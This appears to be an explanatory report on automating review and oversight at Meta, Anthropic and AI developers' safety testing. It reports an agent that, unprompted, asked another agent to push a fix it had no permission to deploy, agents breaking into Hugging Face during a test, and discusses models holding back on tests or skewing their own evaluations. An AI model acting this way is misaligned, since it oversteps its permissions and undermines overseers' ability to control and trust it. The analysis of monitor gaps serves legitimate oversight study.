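The first assessor of Meta's privacy program, the consulting firm Protiviti, found "gaps and weaknesses" in 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). In 2023 the FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it had met all the order's requirements after the first assessment and had kept improving since.

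### How people reviewed products

An older version of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, covering 2024, describes the process before most of the automation. Privacy experts from several departments evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they and the product team disagreed, they had to take the dispute to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive. A later, partly automated check confirmed that engineers had built the agreed protections into the product.

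Meta reviewed about 1,200 products, features and data practices a month in 2023 and 1,400 by January 2025. It had already begun to speed up the process by reusing decisions from earlier reviews of similar projects.

In February 2025, shortly before the main automation began, Meta also gave its privacy teams less authority to delay launches. TipRanks' *Meta curbing privacy teams clout over product releases, Information reports* summarizes the company memo that made this change and called some practices "risk-averse."

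### The plan to automate 90% of assessments

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR described internal documents about the new process. According to Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet.
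3. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met them.
4. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

Previously, risk assessors had to approve every update before it could go out to billions of users. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the change was "empowering product teams" and would simplify decisions.

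Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of youth risk, AI safety and "integrity", Meta's term for matters such as violent content and misinformation.

These accounts could both be true, because a sensitive area can include many harmless changes. Correcting a spelling mistake in a parental control, for example, concerns young people but hardly needs an expert. If most of Meta's projects are this small, 90% of them could well be low-risk. However, Meta has not publicly explained how it defines "low-risk". The FTC order lists products directed to minors as an example of material risk, so Meta would need a good reason to put such a product in the lowest risk tier.

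It is also unclear how much AI decides. In June 2025 Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*). The denial could be consistent with the documents if software matches a team's answers to rules that people wrote. A newer version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* refers to "hundreds of high-quality, reusable internal requirements", such as deleting a user's data within a certain period after the user asks. If the system mostly selects from that list, it is closer to the mechanical procedures that Grove and Meehl studied than to an AI exercising judgment, though it would still replace a person's decision with an automatic one.

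### How a team's answers affect the risk tier

The answers to a questionnaire depend on what the team knows and chooses to mention. Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests accounts to follow based on who has recently been in the same places as the user. The team could answer three plausible questions truthfully and still make the feature look safer than it is.

| Question | Truthful answer | What a reviewer might ask next |
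|---|---|---|
| Does the feature collect new data? | No, the app already collects location | Would users expect the app to use their location for this? |
| Is it directed to minors? | No, it is for all users | Will it suggest teenagers to adults they have never met? |
| Does it show where anyone has been? | No, it shows only names | Could a stalker use it to find someone who has moved? |

A better questionnaire would ask about new uses of existing data, which the FTC order also treats as a possible material risk. Meta can add questions as it learns of problems, but the questionnaire can only cover problems that someone has already thought of.

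Product teams also have a reason to prefer the low-risk label. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not mainly evaluated on privacy. Meta does evaluate them on how quickly they launch products. Even an honest team may learn which answers lead to a manual review and describe its next project in a way that avoids one. The EU's AI Act creates a similar incentive by letting providers decide whether their own systems are high-risk.

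Self-description was also a weakness of the old process, since human reviewers started from forms. Krieger said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". But a reviewer who read a form could ask the questions in the last column. RADAR examines the code change itself, so it does not have to rely on the engineer's description.

Meta says it audits automated decisions. How well this works depends on how many it audits and what the auditors see. Suppose 180 of 1,800 projects a month are high-risk, but teams describe 18 of those in a way that gets them labeled low-risk. A random audit of 5% of the 1,638 projects in the automated group would cover about 82, including on average only one of the 18, and the audit might happen after launch. If the auditor saw only the questionnaire, even that one might pass. Meta could find more of them by auditing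 projects that came close to needing a manual review and by giving auditors the product itself.

### Cuts to the review staff

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Most of the affected employees had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing its decisions later, and people would still review high or novel risks.

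Protti told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate results, so the company needed fewer roles in some areas. Srivastava reports in *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move* that the cuts affected three teams and that Meta merged one of them, Global Security & Privacy, with two other compliance groups. A Meta spokesperson said the changes reflected the program's maturity and the company's "ability to innovate faster while maintaining high compliance standards".

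Production pressure may have played a part. The Week cites reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* suggests instead that Meta might simply have improved a disorganized process until it needed fewer people. It notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s.

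The size of the cut is hard to judge because Meta has not published how many reviewers it had. Meta had said that more than 3,000 people focused primarily on privacy, so 100 jobs would be about 3% of them, but probably a much larger share of the reviewers.

Having fewer reviewers also makes the automation harder to reverse. If Meta automates 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews, people handle the other 180. If Meta later found that 80% was the safer limit, people would have to handle 360 after some of the experienced staff had left.

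### Meta's account in March 2026

By March 2026 Meta was openly presenting AI as the core of the process, which it now calls Risk Review. Protti writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, finds the requirements that apply, and scans product proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing the code.

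Protti writes that "in most cases" AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact problems. The goal is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". This leaves open whether an expert checks each first pass before launch or only a sample afterwards. AI is mainly helping experts prepare if they check every one, but is making most of the decisions if they check only a sample. The second arrangement fits the 2025 documents better.

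Meta justifies the change mainly on grounds of consistency and scale. Two reviewers might impose different conditions on the same feature, whereas a shared set of requirements should lead to the same conditions each time. No reviewer can remember all of the hundreds of data protection laws or notice every amendment. The number of reviews has also risen to about 1,800 a month, 50% more than in 2023, although the newer figure may include more than privacy reviews. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people must provide checks and balances.

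Scanning the code also solves part of the questionnaire problem, because software can flag a contradiction if a team says its feature doesn't use location but the code reads it. The software is less certain to detect that a stalker could misuse the feature. A current language model could probably raise that possibility if Meta asks it to look for misuse as well as missing requirements.

According to the newer version of Meta's privacy page, senior experts decide what a new product needs when existing requirements don't cover it, and "Decisions are then codified into requirements". This turns a judgment step into a mechanical one, because later teams can apply the answer without asking the experts again, much like the Postmaster General in *Mississippi v. Johnson*.

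Having software apply requirements that experts wrote is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but each new requirement can reduce the number of cases that people review, even if no one decides to lower the standard for human review. Old requirements may also suit new products badly. Those written for a shopping chatbot, for example, might miss the risks of one that acts as a lonely teenager's friend. Experts would need to review the requirements from time to time, especially those that software applies most often.

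### Criticism from former staff and EPIC

A former Meta executive told NPR that the process would create higher risks if it meant faster launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". A questionnaire may not replace the opposition of experts, who under the old process could argue with a product team and take the dispute up to the chief executive. Another former employee thought the change "almost seems self-defeating", because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. Krieger accepted that automation could streamline reviews but warned that their quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far.

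The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, has a more fundamental objection. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) argues that AI can only repeat patterns from earlier assessments, while a major purpose of risk assessment is to find new dangers. It also argues that assessors have to consider the society in which people will use a product. Facebook, for instance, should have foreseen discrimination when it let advertisers choose which racial groups would see housing ads.

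Language models can suggest risks that appear in none of a company's past reviews, so the claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong. Meta also says it sends novel cases to people. EPIC's argument about standards is more convincing, because a system trained on Meta's past approvals could learn to approve whatever risks Meta had accepted and apply that standard consistently to thousands of projects.

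Yet EPIC's own best example is a policy that human reviewers approved. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, approved an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji acknowledge that corporate leaders set such policies, whoever does the assessment. They therefore want regulators to require risk assessments that outsiders can examine, and companies to publish them.

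### Regulators and the missing accuracy figures

British campaigners took the NPR report to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. In *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (Molly Rose Foundation, 2025), they asked the regulator to declare that largely automated assessments would not normally be "suitable and sufficient", the standard in British law. Ofcom did not make that declaration. According to *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge* (Figueiredo, 2025), two of its officials said platforms could use AI if people remained accountable. Ofcom also said that the staff who complete, review and approve an assessment must sign it, though signatures alone would not rule out a review in name only.

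Meta planned to treat the European Union differently. According to an internal announcement, its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data there, which suggests that regulation influenced how much the company automated.

The FTC does not appear to have said publicly whether automated reviews satisfy its order. In October 2025 the Center for Digital Democracy (2025) urged the agency to enforce the review requirement when Meta planned to use people's conversations with its AI for advertising. The group argued that the plan was plainly a new or modified practice, and that such conversations can reveal mental health problems and political views. Meta disputes who may enforce the settlement. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told a federal judge only the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction.

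Meta has repeatedly described the automated process as more accurate, but neither Protti's article nor the published parts of the October memo include an error rate or how often auditors overturn an automated decision. Comparing problems in automated and manual reviews would not show which is more accurate, because of the same selection effect that makes RADAR look better than it is. Meta could instead give experts a random sample of automated cases, with access to the product but not to the system's decision, and count how often they would have required more protection. It could also include past projects known to have caused harm, to see whether the system or the experts would have stopped them.

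The independent assessor is well placed to run this test for privacy because the FTC order already requires Meta to send it a list of all its privacy decisions every quarter. The order doesn't require such a list for misinformation or AI safety reviews.

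## Code review and security approval at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has automated much of the review of its own code, some of which it uses to build more AI. Claude writes most of this code, reviews it, and helps decide how many people must approve it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase in the second quarter of 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. In an internal test of speeding up programs that train AI models, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster a year later.

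A fault that gets past review could therefore affect how Anthropic trains or tests its next models. The company has warned that if AI systems designed their own successors, rare cases of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) could become more frequent while people understood them less.

Anthropic's code review rules depend on the codebase. The company keeps Claude Code in separate repositories from its main codebase, and companies that buy its review product choose their own rules. Nearly all the evidence about Anthropic's internal reviews comes from Anthropic itself, which has a commercial interest in good results because it sells the same tools.

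### From "a human call" to a classifier

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Code Review, a product in which several AI agents look for bugs in a code change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says the product comments on changes but does not approve them, because approval is "still a human call". Anthropic was already using the system on nearly every change to its own code.

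That sentence described the product, and the Claude Code team was probably already letting some changes through without a human reviewer. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), published in July, team member Cat Wu described a transition that had taken more than six months, so it must have begun by about January. At first people reviewed every change. When the team concluded that Code Review was catching "100% of the issues" in certain files, it stopped requiring human review of changes to them. By July, Claude alone reviewed many changes to the outer layers of the product. Engineers known as code owners still had to approve changes to the most critical parts, such as Claude Code's standing instructions to the model. Wu said the team eventually aimed to have a process that could run without human involvement.

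Reclassifying one group of files at a time is more careful than automating a whole codebase at once, but a 100% catch rate doesn't prove that Code Review will catch every issue. If it had caught all of the 150 issues people found in a group of files, it could still miss up to 2% of similar issues, by the rule of three. It could also miss any number of issues that people had overlooked.

By summer, Anthropic had also changed how it reviews the security of new projects. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an application that has Claude read a project's design document, compare it with a standard catalog of attack techniques, and suggest protections. The security team later connected the application to records of company policies and past decisions. Once the security team trusted Claude's risk ratings, it let project teams approve their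 own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that this review has become less critical because it was meant to find flaws before a team spent months writing code, and a team can now build several prototypes in hours. Faster building makes flaws easier to fix, but someone still has to find them. Anthropic hires outside testers to attack its major launches, but a project that Claude has rated low-risk probably won't get that extra testing.

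Anthropic's advice to customers changed more slowly. In August, its guide *AI in the PR review loop* still advised them to require a code owner's approval. In October, the Claude Code team announced that a classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, now determined whether each change needed zero, one or two human approvers. On November 23, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a similar option for customers, who can let Claude approve routine changes if their policy allows it. Eight and a half months earlier, the product had left every approval to people.

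### How a change gets into Claude Code

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, sets out the October process:

1. Before anyone submits a change, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it.
2. Conventional automated checks test the change on each platform. If any of them fails, nobody can merge the change.
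3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
4. A separate AI review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either AI review blocks the merge.
5. The classifier reads the change and sets the number of human approvers at zero, one or two.
6. The conventional checks run again on the latest version of the codebase with the change included.
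7. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, with new features behind switches that can turn them off. The company then releases it gradually, with the most cautious users getting it last.
8. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can fix a fault with another change, switch the feature off, or revert the change.

Some changes always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a software developer's critique of the process (paddo, 2026), lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automatic checks. These choices are sensible. A faulty auto-updater could leave the company unable to send users a repair, much as CrowdStrike could not repair computers that no longer started, and an edit to the configuration files could weaken the review of every later change. An agent's approval never counts as a person's,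 so Claude cannot act as a required human approver.

The team has had to limit the AI reviewers too. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. It tracks the number of human approvals and comments per change, and how long changes wait for a person. It uses revert and incident rates as guardrail metrics. Wang reasons that a rise in either would mean the team had only moved human work from reviewing code to repairing it.

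Code review traditionally brings in someone who did not write the change and can question the author's assumptions. Letting the author be the only person involved removes that check. If an engineer asks Claude for a feature, tries it and merges it, perhaps nobody has read the code. The engineer is still responsible, under a team rule that Wang gives as "You land it, you own it". The rule gives engineers a reason to be careful, but it does not protect the company against one who is careless or dishonest.

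### Why Anthropic wants people to read less code

The main reason is volume. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main codebase in May and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). The later figure seems to describe the busiest days. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a chart showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. If reading a change took five minutes, 2,500 changes a day would occupy about 26 people full-time, and 30,000 would occupy more than 300.

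As at Meta, the company's own AI creates most of this production pressure. Anthropic could merge fewer changes, but it would lose some of the speed it gains from Claude. Anthropic also argues that the old process was designed for slower work. Its *AI-Native SDLC playbook* points out that traditional controls assume a person performs every step and that writing code is the slow, expensive part.

Anthropic also argues that people were not reviewing code very thoroughly. Before it introduced Code Review, 16% of its changes received substantive comments, and by March 54% did. In one case, an engineer made a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. Code Review flagged it, and the engineer said they would not have caught it themselves.

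The low comment rate suggests that some human reviews were nominal, though many small changes give a reviewer nothing to comment on. Code Review found issues in only 31% of changes under 50 lines, compared with 84% of those over 1,000. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, so it raises few false alarms, but that rate does not measure how many bugs it misses.

Anthropic distinguishes mechanical work from judgment much as other organizations do. According to its *Running an AI-native engineering org*, people used to review everything, but now Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and people review code where their subject expertise matters. In a talk transcribed as *Running AI native engineering org*, an Anthropic manager said that "most of the mechanical work is already done" when a change reaches a human reviewer. The manager still wanted people for all legal reviews,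 security-sensitive code, and questions of taste.

Checking style is mechanical in the economists' sense, because a programmer can write the rules down. Finding bugs is harder to classify as mechanical, because a reviewer has to work out what the code was supposed to do, and no rule settles that in advance. Anthropic has automated bug-finding because Claude has become good at it.

Anthropic made a similar argument about the permission requests that Claude Code shows before it acts. Users accept 93% of them, so Anthropic built a mode, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which a classifier decides instead. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let through 17% of them. Anthropic warns against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

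### What the revert and incident figures can detect

From June to September, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. If human reviewers had been catching many obvious faults that Claude missed, reverts should have become more common as people read less of the code. The figures are evidence against a rapid collapse in quality.

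The fall in the share of changes reverted does not establish that there were fewer bad changes. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50, or 5%. If it merged 2,000 in September and the share reverted fell by 40%, to 3%, it would have reverted 60. Anthropic gives only minimums for both the growth in changes and the fall in the share reverted, so the number of reverts could have risen or fallen. The guardrail metrics are also rates, so if the number of changes doubled, incidents could double without breaching them.

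The revert rate could fall for reasons that have little to do with review. The additional changes may have been smaller or easier, a selection effect like the one in Meta's figures. Engineers may also have fixed more faults with follow-up changes or by switching off the faulty feature, neither of which would count as a revert. To separate these explanations, the team would have to publish revert rates by risk tier and size of change.

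Some faults would leave both rates unchanged. As at Meta, these include security holes that nobody has exploited yet. An attacker who slipped in a malicious change would also try to keep it hidden. Code can gradually become harder to maintain without causing an incident. A mistake in research code that scores a model's safety tests could make the model look safer than it is without causing a crash.

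Anthropic also estimates that the automated reviews it now uses could have stopped roughly one in three of the bugs that led to earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service. Those bugs got through whatever review the company used at the time, so this is good evidence that Claude can add something to the earlier process. To judge whether Claude can replace human reviewers, Anthropic would need to know how many of the bugs that human reviewers used to catch would get past Claude.

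The estimate could also be too high. Clinton writes that the review agents can use records of past incidents, which would give them an unfair advantage if those records included the bugs in the test. Even if the estimate is right, the agents would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs.

Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its changes. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. These results support Anthropic's experience but have the same weakness. Intercom presumably chose its safest changes for automatic approval, and it may have improved other things at the same time.

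### How Anthropic checks its automated reviewers

Clinton describes several safeguards that apply across the company. Engineers sort the codebase into risk tiers, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Each new AI reviewer starts in a form of shadow mode, where a person must approve its comments until the security team trusts it. The team also tries to get malicious changes past the reviewers. Once a reviewer starts approving changes, people check a sample of its approvals, and they check more of the riskier ones.

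Anthropic logs every automatic approval with the signals and reasoning behind it. It sends these logs, along with records of the agents' other actions and messages, to the system its security staff use to detect intruders. Clinton says they treat the agents as a new kind of insider threat, a term for a trusted member of an organization who might harm it.

The planted malicious changes are probably the best of these tests, because the team knows what the reviewer should find. An audit firm could test its staff the same way, by planting errors in client data. Clinton does not report how many of the planted changes the reviewers caught, or what track record a reviewer needs before it can leave shadow mode.

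As with Utah's prescription renewals, a small random sample would miss most rare faults. Taking more of the sample from high-risk changes improves the odds of catching them if the risk ratings are right, but makes it less likely that the sample will include a dangerous change that Claude has rated as safe. This is the most serious error when the rating also determines whether a person sees the change.

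The Claude Code team also tests its reviewer on past incidents, adding the code change responsible for each one to a set of test cases. According to paddo, the team drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that does not raise its score. New Claude models must go through the same tests. This should prevent the reviewer from losing abilities, but the set contains only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

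### The agent that asked another agent to push a fix

One of Anthropic's agents responds to alerts about faults in the company's production systems. It reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. Anthropic deliberately did not give it permission to deploy fixes.

After a model upgrade, and without being told to, this agent asked another Claude agent over Slack to push the fix. The second agent could write code, so together the two could do something the first could not do alone. A required human review stopped the fix, as Anthropic had intended.

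Clinton concluded that security staff have to consider which other agents an agent can reach, and should limit its access and actions instead of relying on its instructions or on assumptions about what it can do. Anthropic did not ban messages between agents. Its agents now routinely communicate over Slack, where people can read the messages, and the company pays close attention to each agent's identity and permissions.

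The fix may well have been correct, and the agent was apparently trying to do its job. The incident matters because the upgrade changed the agent's behavior in a way its designers had not planned. Tests of whether a new model finds as many bugs as the old one would be unlikely to reveal this kind of change. The human review did not depend on anyone having predicted the change. If the fix had gone to a part of the codebase where changes need no human approver, only automated checks could have stopped it.

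### Criticism from other developers

Claude is the most common reviewer in the October process, and it also wrote about 90% of the code. In paddo's view this is the main weakness, because a blind spot in the model will affect every agent that votes on a bug. Clinton, by contrast, writes that Anthropic's specialized review agents "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate tasks and contexts should make the agents' errors less alike, but Clinton's claim is too strong for agents that run on the same model.

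To test the idea, paddo counted 51 reviews between September 20 and October 27 in which a model from another company checked a change after Claude. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one, such as a refund counted twice, in 29. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. A single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, and some of the bugs may have appeared after Claude's review. The numbers also don't include a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The process Anthropic describes has more stages than paddo's, including conventional tests. Still, a review by a different model costs little, and Anthropic could easily find out what it adds.

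Other developers have questioned how well people will understand the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This is true of most large programs, but usually someone understands each part. Wang acknowledges that one of the two purposes of review is to build a shared understanding of the code. Anthropic's engineers used to ask whoever wrote a piece of code how it worked, and the company now advises them to ask Claude first. Someone approving a risky change may therefore depend on Claude's explanation of it, which makes the human check less independent than it appears.

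Wang and the other two engineers answer the general objection to unread code by calling whether a person read it "an imprecise proxy." They argue that it is better to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check is most likely to catch it. Even paddo agrees. Cigna's doctors and the auditors who signed for skipped tests show how little a person's involvement can mean.

But an AI review is also a proxy. To apply Wang's question, a company has to know what each check catches and misses, and it knows this best for faults that break something soon after release. It has much less evidence that automated checks are enough for hidden security flaws or changes that subtly affect later AI models. The argument for removing human reviewers is therefore stronger for an edit to a menu than for code that trains or tests a model.

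### What customers can now automate

Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched in November, combines Code Review with an agent that fixes problems and a tool called Claude Approvals. The customer writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its codebase and where Claude may approve them. The policy can also use a classifier's output, such as an assessment of how risky a change is. Anthropic's own rules are stricter than the product requires.

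| | Claude Code team | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Do unresolved AI findings block a merge? | Yes | Only if the customer sets this up |
| Can Claude's approval take the place of a person's? | No | It can satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval |
| Can a change merge when nobody but its author has looked at it? | Yes | Yes, if the customer's rules allow it |

Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that the product's review check never blocks a merge by itself. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists ways a change can merge without human review, some of which a customer might not expect. If a policy requires one person, the author can be that person. If it requires none, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone looking at it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes does not start a Code Review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the customer makes a review a condition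 of approval.

Leaving these choices to customers is reasonable, since a hobby project and a payment system need different rules. But a team that wants to clear its backlog can set the number of required approvers to zero more easily than it can build Anthropic's other safeguards. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe mode, the product's version of shadow mode. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude corrected a confusing documentation page and a human documentation reviewer signed off on the change before it merged.

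The policy file is also a possible weak point, because anyone who can change it can remove people from later reviews. The tool applies the version already in the main codebase, so a change cannot loosen the rules for its own approval. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the command for submitting changes through Claude also does not commit edits to files that set rules, so a developer has to commit them by hand. These files include the folder that holds the policy.

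## Safety tests and release decisions at AI developers

Claude writes and reviews code at Anthropic, including some of the code for testing new models. Test results help determine whether a developer releases a model, a decision that the leading developers still leave to people.

### From a trained model to a release

Most of these developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about safety, lists what the frameworks share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development, and an intention not to underestimate what a model can do.

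Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into well-defended computer networks. It gives the model 100 hacking exercises, and a program counts how many it solves. If the model solves 60, someone has to find out why it failed the other 40. The model may lack the skill, a tool may have broken, or the model may have recognized the test and held back. The developer then has to judge whether a model with these results could attack a real company, and whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

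The counting is the only step that is clearly mechanical. The table shows who carries out the other steps under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Automated, with experts for deeper studies | Largely automated, with experts for some dangers | Largely automated, with experts for some dangers |
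| Interpreting results | Staff | Staff, with help from Claude | Staff, who compare scores with preset alert levels |
| Judging whether a model has reached a danger threshold | A group of senior safety staff advises | Staff write a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff assess the model and plan a response |
| Approving release | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body, which reviews the case for safety |

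OpenAI's safety advisers can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. The *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject that advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This makes it clear who is responsible, but those leaders also answer for the company's sales and release dates.

### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

The framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025 distinguishes "scalable evaluations", automated tests that are easily repeated for each new model, from "deep dives", in which experts investigate a danger more thoroughly. A deep dive might involve specialists trying to misuse the model, or a laboratory study of whether it helps novices with biology. OpenAI decides in advance which automated test scores suggest that a model may have reached a danger threshold. If a model reaches such a score, the advisory group can accept the result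 or ask for a deep dive.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* justifies the split between automated tests and deep dives by the pace of releases. The company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

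This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, similar to how Swedish screening programs use a risk score to decide which mammograms get a second reader. It has the same weakness, since a model that scores too low on the automated tests is less likely to get the deep dive that would reveal the mistake. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers they had missed, but OpenAI may not learn about a dangerous ability until somebody uses it.

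Four days before OpenAI published the framework, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests. Eight people familiar with the process said that staff and outside testers had recently had just days to test new models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation.

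Both accounts may be accurate. A test that would take a team weeks can take a program an afternoon, so fewer days do not necessarily mean less testing. But automation speeds up only the tests that someone has already designed, and the GPT-4 tester was describing discoveries that people made while exploring. To investigate this, OpenAI could run its automated tests on old models and count how many of the dangers that took people a long time to find show up in the results. The comparison would be biased toward automation if OpenAI had designed the tests with those discoveries in mind.

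Competition added to the production pressure. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

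Automation has since increased the amount of testing as well as its speed. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Human experts and outside testers also looked for gaps, and OpenAI described its safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release.

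### How the framework has changed in practice

The April 2025 framework is still in force, but OpenAI has said it needs a broader one. The main reason is that a model can do harm before the company decides whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began to require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training.

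One of the new rules is unusual because it makes pausing the default. If an automated monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A reviewer too overworked to reach a conclusion would therefore delay research instead of letting something dangerous continue. With Meta's RADAR, by contrast, a change can go ahead without a reviewer unless an automated check flags it. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so the people on these teams may come to depend on other models to determine whether an alarm is real.

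On August 7, OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it tightened its precautions without waiting for proof. After more tests, it concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Treating a possible danger as real while experts study it is a good rule when tests are ambiguous, although it slows the company down.

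Alongside the framework, OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing releases.

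### Claude and its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model in February 2026, that it had used the model extensively to help evaluate itself. Under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 through Claude Code to debug the evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could use this kind of access to influence the system meant to measure its abilities. It did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it expected the problem to grow if models became more capable and schedules stayed tight, because staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

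Suppose 40 of 400 test tasks fail because a program runs out of time. An engineer asks Claude to fix this, and Claude rewrites the program to stop cleanly after five minutes. The errors disappear, but the model being tested now fails any task that would have taken it six minutes. Its score falls, so it looks less dangerous than it is. The change would look like a routine bug fix, and it would have the same effect whether Claude made an honest mistake or meant to lower the score.

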